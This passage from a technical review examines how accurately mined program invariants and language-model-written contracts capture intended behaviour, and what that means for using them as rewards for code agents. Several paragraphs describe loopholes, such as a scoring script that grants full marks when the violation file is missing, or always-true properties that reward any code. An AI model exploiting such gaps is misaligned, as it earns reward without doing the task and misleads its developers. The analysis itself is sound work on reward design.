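Take *k* = 1. After `open`, the next call in the recorded runs is either `post` or `close`. The same is true after `open`, `post`. The algorithm therefore merges these two states, and `post` now leads from the merged state back to itself. After some tidying up, the automaton is:

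| State | `open` | `post` | `close` |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | go to Open | not allowed | not allowed |
| Open | not allowed | stay in Open | go to Closed |
| Closed | not allowed | not allowed | not allowed |

This automaton accepts any number of posts, although no run had more than two. With *k* = 2, the algorithm would keep the two states separate, because two posts can follow `open` but only one can follow `open`, `post`. The automaton would then reject a third post. Kang and Lo explain that, in general, a small *k* merges states that ought to be separate, while a large *k* generalises too little. Some variants also use value properties, and merge two states only if Daikon's invariants place the object in the same abstract state.

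A monitor based on this automaton tracks the state of each ledger and reports a violation when a call is not allowed in that state. It would catch an edit that posts to a ledger before opening it, which the mined properties of `allocate` would miss. Like other mined invariants, the automaton can be wrong. No recorded run reopened a closed ledger, so the automaton rejects reopening one, even if the developers meant to allow it.

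### Contracts written from documentation

All of these miners eliminate candidates by observing the program's behavior, but a language model can instead write down the intended behavior. In *Beyond Postconditions* (Richter and Wehrheim, 2025), the model sees a function's name, parameters, documentation and surrounding context, but not its implementation. It then writes a *contract*, a set of preconditions and postconditions that a program can check.

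Richter and Wehrheim give the example of a function that returns the largest prime factor of a number *n*, where the documentation says that *n* is greater than 1 and not prime. A contract without this precondition would produce false alarms. In the example, a checking tool gave a correct implementation the invalid input *n* = 1 and reported a bug. Their contracts therefore report an invalid call when the inputs break a precondition, and faulty code when the inputs are valid but the result breaks a postcondition. The same distinction would help in a reward for code agents, since a broken precondition points to the calling code and a broken postcondition points to the function itself.

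They also call a contract *sound* if it accepts only valid inputs and a correct program never violates it on those inputs, and *complete* if every faulty program violates it on at least one input. The properties mined from `allocate` are unsound because a correct program can return descending shares, and incomplete because `[10, 90]` passes as an equal split of 100 cents.

A model that read only the description "divides a whole number of cents in proportion to a list of weights" would have good reason to propose proportionality but no reason to propose that `total` is at least 60. However, the description does not specify which share gets a spare cent. The model might invent a rule, such as giving spare cents to the largest weight, and the contract would then reject the repair that gives the cent to the first share.

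Gidey, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Better Specifications, Better Code*, try to catch such errors without running code. A model compares each contract with the task description and looks for clauses that are wrong, vague or missing, and for clauses whose formula disagrees with their explanation in words. In one example, the explanation correctly covered every contiguous segment of a list, but the formula performed the calculation only once. This method depends on the model noticing the mismatch, whereas a miner can rely on a run to expose a false formula if the run includes the right input.

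Bugs also affect the two approaches differently. Suppose that someone mines the faulty version of `allocate` and includes the call from the bug report, which returns `[33, 33, 33]`. The shares add up to 99, so the miner discards the rule that they must add up to `total`, the one property that would have revealed the bug. The faulty code does not change a rule stated in the documentation. When Arvan and colleagues mined faulty programs to see whether the resulting properties could expose bugs, they left out the tests that triggered those bugs. An agent's developers would have to do something similar, or mine a version of the program that they trust. Oca's language model also reads the method's code, so a bug there could still influence its proposals.

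### Held, violated or never reached

A monitor has to count how often it checks each invariant as well as how often the invariant fails. Otherwise, an invariant that held on every check looks the same as one that execution never reached, because neither produces any failures.

Daikon comes with two tools for checking properties it has already mined. One looks for violations in a saved trace. The other inserts checks into a Java program. When a check fails, the program continues and the tool adds the violation to a list. If the check itself causes an error, the tool records this in a separate list, whereas Oca treats an error as a failed check. Keeping errors separate seems safer for a reward, because an error may only mean that an edit has changed the data and the monitor is out of date.

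Daikon can save violations to a file, but it writes the file just before the program exits normally. If the program ends by calling Java's `System.exit`, as the testing tool JUnit does, Daikon writes no file. A scoring script that treated a missing file as a clean result would then give every edit full marks.

Oca's probes would also need to change to serve as monitors for an agent. During mining, one counterexample is enough to reject a candidate, so Oca disables it permanently. But an agent may break a property with one edit and restore it with the next, so the monitor should restart after each edit. Perhaps it should also keep counting failures after the first, so that a reward can distinguish code that fails on one call from code that fails on every call.

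### What a finite run can settle

Even a perfect monitor sees only a limited number of calls, and what it can conclude from them depends on the kind of property:

| Property | Can a run show that it is false? | Can a run show that it is true? |
|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to `total` on this call | yes | yes |
| The shares add up to `total` on every possible call | yes | no |
| Some call leaves a spare cent | no | yes |
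| Every ledger that the program opens is eventually closed | no | no |

Most mined invariants are claims about every possible call. One violation refutes such a claim for the current version of the program, but no number of successful checks proves it.

The claim about ledgers is harder to test, because if a run stops while a ledger is still open, the program might have closed it later. A monitor can check a stricter claim, that the program closes every ledger before it exits. But if the agent's time limit cuts the run short, the monitor can't determine whether the program would have closed a ledger that is still open.

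Some properties compare two calls. For example, swapping two unequal weights should swap their shares when no rounding is needed. A monitor that examines one call at a time cannot check such properties, but an Oca expression could make the second call itself, as long as `allocate` has no side effects.

A violation also doesn't show whether the code or the property is wrong. For example, the repaired `allocate` breaks the false rule about ascending shares. Rerunning the same code would give the same result, so finding out which is wrong requires evidence of what the developers intended, such as documentation, a trusted test or the reference patch.

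## How often are mined invariants right, and how much do they miss?

Published estimates of how often mined invariants are right range from about 25% to 90%, partly because studies measure different things. *Precision* is the share of reported properties that are correct. *Recall* is the share of a reference specification, usually written by people, that a tool recovers. Studies of mined automata count sequences of calls instead of properties, and some studies count how many real bugs the properties expose.

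### Precision and recall for `allocate`

Three of the six properties mined from `allocate` are valid, so their precision is 3/6, or 50%. Measuring recall requires a specification to compare them with. A programmer might write four rules for this function:

- The shares add up to `total`.
- There is one share per weight.
- No share is negative.
- Each share is within one cent of its exact proportional amount.

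The mined properties include every rule except the last, so recall is 3/4, or 75%.

Precision and recall both depend on how mined properties are matched to the written rules. Daikon would not print the rule about negative shares, because its false bound of 10 implies that rule. Two of the five properties it would print are valid, so precision is 40%. Recall is then 50% if a mined property must be equivalent to the written rule, and 75% if it only has to imply the rule. *SpecAgent* (2026), which describes a tool that uses a language model to write specifications, requires equivalence and checks it with a program verifier.

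Neither figure shows which rules matter most. The missing rule is the one about proportions, which is the whole purpose of the function.

For a mined automaton, precision is the share of accepted sequences that are legal, and recall is the share of legal sequences that it accepts. If the developers allow a closed ledger to be reopened, the ledger automaton has perfect precision but imperfect recall, and a monitor based on it would raise a false alarm at each reopening. Low recall therefore causes false alarms with an automaton, but missed errors with a list of properties.

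### How many reported invariants are false?

The most recent measurements come from the October 2026 comparison in which Arvan and colleagues ran Oca and Daikon on real Java projects:

| Measure | Oca | Daikon |
|---|---|---|
| False invariants in a sample of 50 | 9 (18%) | 38 (76%) |
| Real bugs exposed, out of 25 | 9 | 4 |
| Running time on 11 projects | 566 minutes | 2,817 minutes |
| Disk space on 11 projects | 27 GB | 827 GB |

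The samples came from 19 methods in six projects. One researcher removed anything that identified the tool and rewrote Daikon's invariants as Java expressions. Two others then read the code and judged independently whether each invariant followed from the program's meaning and its programmers' intent, or had merely held in the observed runs. They agreed on 89 of the 100 invariants. *Cohen's kappa* corrects such a figure for agreement by chance:

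kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

The result was 0.780, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half of the invariants.

A third author settled the 11 disagreements. The paper has only three authors, so this was presumably the person who had prepared the sample and knew which tool had produced each invariant. Bias in these decisions could not explain the result, because even if all 11 had gone against Daikon and were reversed, Daikon would still have 18 more false invariants than Oca.

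The exact percentages are less certain, because each tool was judged on 50 invariants. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 10% to 31% for Oca and from 63% to 86% for Daikon. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because invariants from the same method tend to be right or wrong together. For three of the six projects, Daikon could not produce results from a full trace, so the researchers gave it a trace that skipped some of the later calls. Those calls might have disproved some invariants, so leaving them out could have raised Daikon's share of false ones. Oca used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from 2025, and a newer model might propose better candidates.

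Daikon also reported far more invariants than Oca on the six projects, 498,100 compared with 20,518. If the rates in the samples held for the whole output, which is a rough assumption, Daikon would have found about 120,000 valid invariants and Oca about 17,000. But many of Daikon's carry little information. For the Spring method that Oca found returns a value of the right type unchanged, Daikon reported only that the call does not modify a certain field. Daikon's templates also cannot express invariants that call one of the project's own methods or relate more than three variables, which make up an average of 28% and 5% of Oca's invariants, respectively, across all 11 projects.

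### Why earlier estimates differ

Earlier studies of Daikon found very different levels of precision. Hellendoorn, Polozov and colleagues (*Are My Invariants Valid?*, 2019) had experienced developers label 499 of Daikon's invariants. Chircop, Colombo and Micallef (*Exploring the Link Between Test Suite Quality and Automatic Specification Inference*, 2017) compared its output with a specification they had written for their own banking program. Staats, Hong and colleagues (*Understanding User Understanding*, 2012) tried to disprove its invariants for three small classes. They also quote the result of Polikarpova, Ciupa and Meyer (*A comparative study of programmer-written and automatically inferred contracts*, 2009).

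| Study | Code | Tests used for mining | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polikarpova and colleagues | Eiffel programs | Large test suites | 90% on average |
| Staats and colleagues | Three small Java classes | 1,000 random inputs per class | 65% to 83% |
| Hellendoorn and colleagues | 35 methods in seven C# projects | The projects' own tests | 32% |
| Chircop and colleagues | One Java program of 1,549 lines | 9 to 140 handwritten tests | 27% to 32% |
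| Arvan and colleagues | 19 methods in six Java projects | The projects' own tests | 24% |

The high estimates come from large or randomly generated test suites, and the low ones from tests that developers or researchers wrote by hand. Code agents usually train on tasks from real repositories with handwritten tests, so the low estimates are probably the better guide.

Different standards account for part of the gap. Staats and colleagues left out preconditions, several of which were clearly false. Hellendoorn and colleagues included them and found 26.5% valid, compared with 35.7% of postconditions. They also classed 25.7% of all invariants separately, as properties unrelated to anything the method uses. Excluding these would raise the valid share from 32% to 43%. Chircop and colleagues were especially strict. If the tests had only deposited 35 or more, they counted the property that a deposit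 is at least 35 as wrong, because the real limit is 0.

An early study, Nimmer and Ernst (2002), reported better results because it used a less demanding standard. It measured how much Daikon's output had to change before a static checker, which analyses code without running it, could verify that output. With small test suites, Daikon found nearly everything the checker needed to rule out runtime exceptions, but a function that raises no exceptions can still return the wrong answer.

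Precision looks even worse when researchers count alarms instead of properties. *How effective are existing Java API specifications for finding bugs* examined violations of rules about how programs should use Java's standard library. Of 200 randomly sampled violations of mined rules, 97.89% were false alarms. Handwritten rules also produced mostly false alarms (82.81% of 652 violations). This is partly because valid rules are rarely broken in code that mostly works, so false rules cause most of the alarms. Checking the rules did reveal real errors, and developers had fixed or accepted 76 of the 95 bugs the researchers reported.

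### Removing the false ones

People are not very good at recognising false invariants, which limits how well they can filter them out by hand. Staats and colleagues gave 30 students one Java class each and had them write five invariants of their own to get to know the code. The students then marked between 84 and 127 mined invariants as correct or incorrect. Depending on the class and the group of students, they misjudged on average 26.1% to 58.6% of the incorrect invariants and 9.1% to 31.7% of the correct ones. None of the factors the researchers examined, including the students' experience and the complexity of the code, clearly explained the errors. The students worked on paper, with limited time and unfamiliar code, so a project's own developers might do better, but they still could not check hundreds of thousands of Daikon invariants by hand.

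Hellendoorn and colleagues trained a neural network to predict whether a mined invariant is valid, given the invariant and the method's source code. To get training examples without human labels, they ran a random tenth of each project's tests, repeated this 100 times, and mined invariants from each run. They labelled an invariant invalid if only some of the runs supported it. On a set of invariants labelled by people, the network ranked a valid invariant above an invalid one 83.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A network given the invariant without the code did so 60.9% of the time.

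This suggests that the code contains information about validity that the runs lack, which may help explain Oca's advantage, since its model reads the code before proposing invariants. However, the test was easier than real use because it covered only the simpler types of invariant and left out the irrelevant ones. The automatic labels were also unreliable. Nearly 30% of the invariants that people judged invalid had been labeled valid because they held on every run.

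### Which bugs the invariants expose

A valid invariant may still be useless for finding errors. Arvan and colleagues therefore tested both tools on Defects4J, a collection of real Java bugs that includes the faulty and repaired versions of each program. The procedure for each bug was:

1. Run the faulty version's tests, except those that trigger the bug, and mine invariants.
2. Run the tests that trigger the bug and note which invariants fail.
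3. Discard any of these that also fail on the repaired version.

The last step removes false invariants that fail only because the input is unusual. A bug counts as exposed if at least one invariant remains.

The researchers used five bugs from each of five projects. The tools exposed the following numbers of them:

| Tool | Collections | Codec | Math | Gson | Cli | Share of all 25 bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
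| Oca | 5 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 36% |
| Daikon | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 16% |

Oca's lead comes almost entirely from the Collections project. On the other four projects, it exposed 4 of 20 bugs and Daikon exposed 3. However, the selection of projects favoured Daikon, because the researchers piloted the experiment on 16 projects and kept only those on which both tools finished within 72 hours. Daikon's tracing ran out of time on ten and crashed on another, which left five.

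Endres, Fakhoury and colleagues (2024), whom Arvan and colleagues cite, found that postconditions a model wrote from documentation would detect only 64 of 525 Defects4J bugs, or 12%.

One of the Math bugs shows that even a false invariant can be useful. The affected method computes a sum of squared errors, which cannot be negative, but rounding in the faulty version produced a result of about −7.1 × 10⁻¹⁵. Both tools exposed the bug because they had mined the property that the result is at least 0. This property is strictly false, because the documentation also allows the method to return NaN ("not a number") when it has too little data, and NaN is not at least 0. Oca also found a second property that allows for NaN and that Daikon's templates could not express.

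More often, though, false invariants are a hindrance. *SemLoc* (2026) used violated properties to rank lines of faulty programs by how likely they were to contain the bug. The faulty line ranked first in 3.8% of programs with Daikon's invariants (78.0 per program) and in 32.2% with properties from language models (3.4 per program). The models had an advantage because they were given the failing tests, while Daikon used only the passing ones. But adding Daikon's invariants to the models' properties made the ranking worse. With gpt-oss-120b, the share of programs where the faulty line ranked first fell from 38.4% to 31.1%, because the extra invariants failed in places unrelated to the bug.

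### What mining costs

Two projects account for most of the time and space Daikon used in the comparison by Arvan and colleagues. Netty, a networking library, took 1,550 of the 2,817 minutes, and Hudi, a data platform, took 683 of the 827 GB. Daikon was faster than Oca on four of the 11 projects, including Spring, where Daikon took 2 minutes and Oca took 91.

The totals also make Daikon look better than it was, because they leave out failed runs. For the three projects where Daikon couldn't use a full trace, they count only the run on a shortened trace. Netty's full trace took 59.8 hours to record and filled 2.3 TB, and Daikon then worked on it for another 10.5 hours before failing.

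Oca's running time is easier to predict because it grows roughly in proportion to the number of program points. Oca also uses a language model, which cost about $55 for all 11 projects. The average was $5 and 51 minutes per project, which is modest for mining a project once. But a training set with thousands of tasks, each based on a different version of some project, could need thousands of such runs.

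### How much of a specification goes missing

Chircop and colleagues measured recall directly. Their specification for the banking program contained 917 properties, and they ran Daikon nine times with different combinations of tests. In the following selection, branch coverage is the share of the program's decision outcomes that the tests exercise:

| Tests | Branch coverage | Recall | Precision |
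|---|---|---|---|
| 9 unit tests with invalid requests | 7.2% | 20.5% | 26.7% |
| All 46 unit tests | 16.9% | 52.5% | 31.8% |
| 50 integration tests with valid requests | 61.4% | 93.1% | 29.6% |
| All 140 tests | 90.4% | 97.9% | 27.7% |

Better coverage raised recall almost fivefold but barely changed precision. Tests that reach more of the program give Daikon more places to infer properties, both correct and incorrect. From the smallest set of tests to the largest, correct properties rose from 188 to 898 and incorrect ones from 517 to 2,340. The tests used fixed values, so adding more of them gave each method few new inputs, and varied inputs matter more than coverage for removing false invariants.

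The recall of 97.9% overstates Daikon's coverage because the written specification was incomplete. Daikon found some correct properties that the specification lacked, and recall fell to 77.7% when the researchers added such properties to the reference. More importantly, as with `allocate`, the mined list covered most of the specification by count but missed the main thing the method does. None of the nine runs recovered the rule that a deposit raises the balance by the amount deposited. Daikon can express this rule, but the tests varied too little to justify reporting it.

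That evidence also comes from only one program, which the researchers wrote themselves. Chircop and colleagues report that Polikarpova and colleagues, using a large test suite, recovered 59% of the properties programmers had written, counting a property as recovered if the mined ones implied it.

### How complete are postconditions written by language models?

A language model can propose a function's main property directly, so it might miss less. Studies usually measure completeness, meaning how well the properties reject faulty code, because a set of properties can be correct and still useless. As *Spec-Harness* (2026) points out, a postcondition that is always true gets a perfect score for correctness.

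*POSTCONDBENCH* (Zhang and Zhai, 2026) tests models on 420 Python and Java methods from 121 open-source projects. Zhang and Zhai introduced small defects to make an average of about 24 faulty copies of each method. A set of postconditions counts as correct if it holds throughout the project's tests, and as complete if it also fails on every faulty copy.

| Model | Correct, one attempt | Complete, one attempt | Complete, best of five |
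|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48.3% | 25.5% | 44.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 62.9% | 20.7% | 29.2% |

Claude was more often correct but less often complete, so ranking by correctness alone would put the model that misses more first. Zhang and Zhai inspected 50 cases in which a correct set had failed to reject a faulty copy. In 78% of them, the postconditions constrained the return value too loosely, for example by giving only its type or a broad range. The properties mined from `allocate` had the same weakness. When Claude saw only the code, its completeness fell from 38.8% for methods under 20 lines to 7.6% for those of 40 lines or more.

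In a sample of 50 incorrect postconditions, 54% were wrong because they misused the specification language. Adding a short explanation of the language to the prompt raised Claude's correctness to 81.4%, but its completeness only to 28.3%.

A set of properties is complete only if it catches every faulty copy, so one that catches 23 of 24 still fails. Richter and Wehrheim tested contracts that GPT-5 wrote from the descriptions of 164 short Python problems. When the researchers supplied inputs that triggered the errors, 39.5% of the sound contracts rejected every faulty program, compared with 29.9% when a verification tool had to find those inputs itself. However, the tool detected 73.0% of the individual faulty programs using at least one sound contract. An incomplete set of properties can therefore catch most errors in small, well-described functions.

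Passing the tests is also weak evidence that a postcondition is right. When Richter and Wehrheim asked GPT-5 for postconditions without preconditions, 86.6% passed the tests, but only 13.0% still held when the tool searched for violations on any input. Most of the failures came from inputs that the function was never meant to accept. Asking for preconditions as well raised the 13.0% to 81.1%. Prasetya, Kifetew and Prandi (2026), in *Talk is Cheap, Logic is Hard*, found a smaller gap of the same kind. They checked postconditions with handwritten tests that covered every branch of the program, then added automatically generated tests. The new tests showed that 9.6% of the Claude 3.7 Sonnet answers that had passed the handwritten tests were wrong.

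All of these models are at least a year old, so current ones may do better. A program verifier can also help by removing incorrect specifications. *SpecSyn* (2026) used a verifier's feedback this way and reached a precision of 96.68% with GPT-5. *SpecGen* (2024) obtained specifications that a verifier could confirm for 279 of 385 programs, compared with 72 for Daikon. Neither figure measures how much the specifications leave out.

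This kind of filtering needs a verifier that can analyse the code, which is difficult for large programs in languages such as Python. The verifier also proves only that a property holds for the program as written, so if the program contains a bug, a verified property may describe the buggy behaviour.

### Missing properties in a reward

When precision is low, false invariants can reduce the reward for a correct patch. Low recall lets a wrong patch keep its full reward, because the reward depends only on the properties in the list and some are missing.

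If someone removed all the false invariants for `allocate` and kept the three valid ones, precision would be 100%. But a function that gives every cent to the first person would still receive the same reward as a correct one. For two equal weights it returns `[100, 0]`, which has two shares that add up to the total, and neither is negative. Training on these invariants alone would therefore not reward an agent for dividing the total in proportion to the weights. That reward would still have to come from the final tests.

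Filtering can lower recall further, because filters also remove valid invariants. If a reviewer deleted a fifth of the valid invariants, which is within the range of error for the students in the user study, a recall of 75% would fall to 60%. A strict filter might therefore keep correct patches from being rejected but let more wrong ones through.

The Defects4J results give a rough idea of how often the missing properties would matter. For 16 of the 25 bugs, Oca had no invariant that failed on the faulty version and held on the repaired one, even when the tests triggered the bug. An agent that fixed one of those bugs would have gained no reward from the monitors for the fix.

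## Why do mined invariants overfit, and what reduces it?

A mined invariant overfits when it describes the observed runs rather than what the program is supposed to do. The inputs may have been too similar, or the miner may have tested so many candidates that some held by chance. The invariant may also reflect a bug in the program, or a detail of its implementation that other correct implementations don't share. More tests help with only some of these causes.

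### Narrow inputs

The project's tests for `allocate` always list the weights in ascending order, so one of the six mined properties is that the shares are in ascending order. For a total of 80 and weights `[3, 1]`, the correct answer is `[60, 20]`, which violates this property. A faulty function that sorted its results would return `[20, 60]` and satisfy all six, while the correct function satisfies only five. A reward that gave equal credit for each property would score the faulty function higher.

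Adding tests helps only if some of them violate the false property. More calls like the recorded ones would never remove it. If the tests instead chose two unequal weights at random, about half the calls would put the larger weight first, and the false property would have roughly a 0.1% chance of surviving ten calls.

Different authors can also leave the same gap in their tests. *ClassInvGen* (Sun, Agashe et al., 2025) ran Daikon on nine C++ data structures, using tests written by a language model, and checked the mined invariants against a separate set of unit tests. Of the 47 invariants that passed both, 7 were false. One was that the elements of a vector are always in increasing order, which held in both sets of tests because they happened to add smaller values first. Another was that a queue always has a capacity of 10. Checking invariants against held-out tests, a standard precaution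 against overfitting, is therefore less effective when those tests follow the same habits as the tests used for mining.

Language models can pick up a similar bias from reading code. When Arvan and colleagues showed the model where the rest of the project called a method, it sometimes proposed properties specific to those callers.

### Many candidates and few runs

Suppose that a property fails on a fraction *p* of runs. The probability that *n* independent runs all miss the failure is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting this to 0.05 and solving for *p* gives a 95% upper bound on the violation rate of a property that has never failed:

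*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n* when *n* is large

| Runs without a violation | Exact upper bound | 3/*n* |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | – |
| 3 | 63% | 100% |
| 10 | 26% | 30% |
| 60 | 4.9% | 5% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1% |

Even if the three recorded calls to `allocate` were a random sample, a property that held on all of them could still fail on more than half of future calls. Some miners require even less evidence. Kang and Lo's miner keeps a rule about the order of calls if it held at least once and never failed.

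The bound applies to one property chosen in advance, but a miner tests thousands at once. If 10,000 candidates each fail on 5% of runs, the expected number that survive 60 runs is

10,000 × 0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 460

If another 200 candidates were true, the miner would report about 660 properties, of which 30% would be correct. These numbers are only an illustration, but 30% is close to the precision that several studies measured with handwritten tests. Related candidates tend to survive together, which makes the count less predictable but doesn't change its average.

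Bringing the expected number of false survivors below one would take 180 runs. Properties that fail less often take more runs to remove. If all 10,000 candidates failed on only 1% of runs, about 5,500 would survive 60 runs, and getting the expected number below one would take 917. Being 95% confident that no survivor has a violation rate above 5% requires 238 runs with the simplest correction for multiple tests, compared with about 60 without it.

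Proposing fewer and better candidates also reduces overfitting. The miner SpecFuzzer (Molina, d'Amorim and Aguirre, 2022), by contrast, generates candidates at random from a grammar. This saves people from writing templates, but Molina and colleagues acknowledge that many candidates may survive because only the test suite filters them. Oca allows at most five candidates per program point, so fewer false ones are likely to pass by chance, which may partly explain its lower rate of false invariants.

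### One implementation, or a faulty one

Some false invariants hold on every possible run of the program that the miner observes, so no test of that program can refute them. Consider `allocate(100, [1, 2])`, whose exact shares are 33⅓ and 66⅔ cents. The faulty version rounds both down. One correct version gives spare cents to the shares on the left, and another gives them to the shares on the right:

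| Property | Faulty version: `[33, 66]` | Spare cents to the left: `[34, 66]` | Spare cents to the right: `[33, 67]` |
|---|---|---|---|
| The shares add up to `total` | violated | held | held |
| No share is rounded up | held | violated | violated |
| The last share is never rounded up | held | held | violated |
| The shares are in ascending order | held | held | held |

The faulty version never rounds a share up. A correct repair sometimes has to, because shares that are all rounded down cannot add up to the total unless the exact shares are whole numbers. A monitor mined from the faulty program would therefore penalise every correct fix.

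The rule about the last share holds on every input if the code hands out spare cents from the left, because there are always fewer spare cents than shares. But the bug report doesn't say who should get a spare cent, so the rule only describes one programmer's choice. If the reference patch starts from the left, a monitor mined from it would penalise an agent whose code starts from the right.

Neither the program a code agent starts from nor the code it writes is a safe source of invariants. The starting program is often faulty because the agent's task is to repair it. As Haeri and Ghelichi note in *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), models often write code that looks correct on typical inputs but fails on edge cases. Mining invariants from runs on typical inputs would miss these errors, and mining them from runs on edge cases could record the errors as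 intended behaviour.

One partial remedy is to hide the implementation from the model that proposes the properties. *Can Formal Specifications Be Synthesized from Tests Alone?* (2026) describes a system that gives a model the test code and sanitised observations from runs, but not the program's code. The model therefore cannot copy a rounding rule from the source, although it may still infer the rule from the observed results. But the system validates the specifications against the implementation, so a faulty program could cause it to reject a correct rule, such as the one about the sum of the shares.

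### Why the bounds stop applying during training

The 3/*n* bound assumes that the runs are independent and that future runs come from the same distribution. Ordinary tests are often not independent. *Error Propagation Analysis for Multithreaded Programs* (2023) repeatedly ran programs on the same input and found that the mined invariants stopped changing within five runs. Thread timing therefore had little further effect on the invariants, but five repeats of one input provide almost no evidence about other inputs. Similarly, 60 tests that share a set-up routine might provide only as much evidence as a few independent runs.

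Training breaks the second assumption, because each edit can change which calls occur and what values they contain. Suppose that no kind of call is more than *c* times as common during training as it was during mining. A property's violation rate can then be up to *c* times higher, so the approximate bound becomes

3*c*/*n*

With 60 runs, the bound is 20% if *c* is 4. If *c* is 20, it reaches 100% and excludes nothing.

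No value of *c* is large enough if an edit introduces a kind of call that was absent during mining. For example, the agent might add a feature that lists customers by the date they joined, so the weights reach `allocate` in no particular order. The rule about ascending shares never failed during mining, but with two customers per call it could now fail about half the time, even though `allocate` hasn't changed.

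Training also makes high-scoring edits more likely, so a monitor's mistakes influence which programs it checks next. The original runs are not a random sample of those programs' runs. Mining again from the agent's current code would provide more relevant runs, but would also bring back the risk of learning invariants from a faulty program.

### Searching for a counterexample

A tool can expose false properties by searching for tests that break them. Kang and Lo built DICE to do this for rules about the order of calls. For each mined rule, DICE uses EvoSuite to search for a test that breaks it. EvoSuite is a test generator that repeatedly selects the best tests from a population, then changes and recombines them.

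Take the false rule that `open` never follows `close`, which survives because no recorded run reopened a ledger. DICE would rank possible tests from best to worst as follows:

1. The test closes a ledger and reopens it, which breaks the rule.
2. The test closes a ledger but does not reopen it.
3. The test opens a ledger but never closes it.
4. The test calls neither method.

The ranking keeps tests that are only a call or two away from a counterexample. No test can break a true rule, so DICE abandons a goal after 100 generations without success. It also starts again with new tests if 100 generations pass without breaking any rule.

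Kang and Lo tested DICE on three Java classes for which human experts had labelled every possible rule of the relevant forms. An average of 621.7 rules per class were false. DICE found counterexamples to about 580 of them (93%), compared with about 436 (70%) for EvoSuite alone. This still left a poor set of monitors because so many of the possible rules were false. The three classes had 133 true rules in total, and 125 false ones survived the search, so nearly half of the surviving rules would be false even if DICE removed no true ones.

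DICE also uses the new traces to build an automaton. Kang and Lo scored the automata by *F-measure*, which combines precision and recall. Over 11 classes, DICE averaged 87.8, compared with 68.4 for DSM, an earlier miner. DICE's automaton builder scored 84.1 with ordinary EvoSuite tests, so most of the improvement did not depend on the targeted search. The difference in score between the two kinds of tests was statistically significant for only 4 of the 11 classes.

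The targeted tests mainly raised recall, from 81.9% to 88.3%, while precision fell slightly. For an automaton, higher recall means fewer false alarms, so the tests would still be useful for a reward. But more varied traces don't help every miner. DSM's score fell from 68.4 to 63.4 when it used the traces from DICE, perhaps because it handles rare but legal calls badly.

DICE's search relies on the program to reject illegal calls. It ignores a call that raises an exception, along with any calls after it, and tries to exclude tests that leak files or network connections. Otherwise, it treats any call the program accepts as legal. If a faulty ledger silently accepted a `post` after `close`, the search could refute the valid rule forbidding that call. A stronger search can therefore refute more valid rules when the program is wrong.

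A counterexample can also remove a rule that was nearly right. Suppose developers forbid posting to a closed ledger until someone reopens it. The legal sequence `open`, `close`, `open`, `post` refutes the simpler rule that `post` never follows `close`. DICE cannot replace the refuted rule with the correct one, which involves three methods, because its templates relate only two. Kang and Lo found the same problem in a class that splits text into pieces and can restart from the beginning.

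### Counterexamples written by a language model

A language model can read a mined assertion and write a test intended to break it. *Improving Dynamic Specification Inference with LLM-Generated Counterexamples* (Balestra, Nolasco and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to assertions from SpecFuzzer. The new tests ruled out up to 11.68% of the invalid assertions. Adding these tests to the mining process raised precision by up to 7% without reducing recall.

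Even the best of these results left at least 88% of the invalid assertions in place. In the sample of Daikon's output that Arvan and colleagues inspected, 76% of the invariants were false. If the same method removed 11.68% of those false invariants, about 74% of the remaining invariants would still be false.

The results look much worse than DICE's 93%, but the two tools started from different sets of candidate invariants. DICE received every possible rule, including many that a short test could refute. SpecFuzzer's assertions had already survived a test suite, so the easiest ones to refute were gone. A reward based on mined invariants would also start from candidates that had survived tests, so Balestra and colleagues' result is probably the better guide to how much an extra round of tests would help.

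Other tools find the counterexamples by mechanical search. *SpecPylot* (2026) presents a tool that uses a model to write contracts for Python code. The tool then refines the contracts with counterexamples from *symbolic execution*, which treats inputs as unknowns and solves for values that break a condition. *The Jagged Neurosymbolic Frontier* describes Code-Augur, a security tool in which a model writes invariants into the source code and a fuzzer tries to break them by generating large numbers of inputs. Both methods can find inputs that a person or model would not think of.

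### Proposing invariants and tests together

In ClassInvGen, the system that Sun and colleagues built, the model produces the tests at the same time as the invariants. It works as follows:

1. A language model reads a class and proposes both invariants and sequences of calls, without stating what the calls should return.
2. The system runs the proposed sets of tests and selects the one that executes the largest share of the code.
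3. It discards any invariant that fails to compile or that these tests break.
4. It returns the failures to the model, which can try to repair them.

Leaving out the expected results makes the tests easier to write, since they only have to put the object into many different states.

Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o on the nine data structures. Without the generated tests, the model produced an average of 25 invariants per structure, and 77% passed the separate unit tests. Filtering left 17, and one round of repairs raised that to 22, all of which passed. Passing is weak evidence, because Daikon's seven false invariants had passed the same unit tests. But the researchers also checked the model's surviving invariants by hand and judged them all correct. Daikon had mined from the same generated tests, so the difference probably comes from the model's ability to read the code and its comments.

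The method also worked reasonably well on a much larger class from Z3, a widely used solver for logical constraints. The model proposed 56 invariants, many of them repeats. One of Z3's main authors sorted the distinct ones into 11 that were correct and useful, 5 that were correct but of limited use, 16 that were correct but useless, and 2 that were wrong. The existing unit tests caught both wrong ones. One useless invariant stated that a Boolean variable is either true or false, so an agent would be rewarded for satisfying it whatever code it wrote.

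Sun and colleagues fixed several bugs in the nine data structures before the experiment and treated the fixed versions as correct. The perfect score therefore does not show how the filter performs on a faulty program, where it would keep properties that match the bug and discard those that expose it.

Generated tests can also be invalid. Sun and colleagues give the example of a test that removes an element before adding any, which could eliminate a valid invariant. For `allocate`, a test might pass a total of −5 with weights `[1, 4]` and get `[-1, -4]`. This would refute the rule that no share is negative, even though the function isn't meant to divide negative amounts. Reliable preconditions would prevent such mistakes, but miners also get preconditions wrong.

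### Keeping what several implementations share

If several correct programs solve the same task in different ways, a property that holds for only one of them is probably not a requirement. Comparing the two correct versions of `allocate` keeps the rule about the sum and removes both the rule about the last share and the faulty version's rule that no share is rounded up. But it also keeps the rule about ascending shares, because both versions satisfy it on `allocate(100, [1, 2])`. The comparison still needs varied inputs, such as a call with weights `[3, 1]`.

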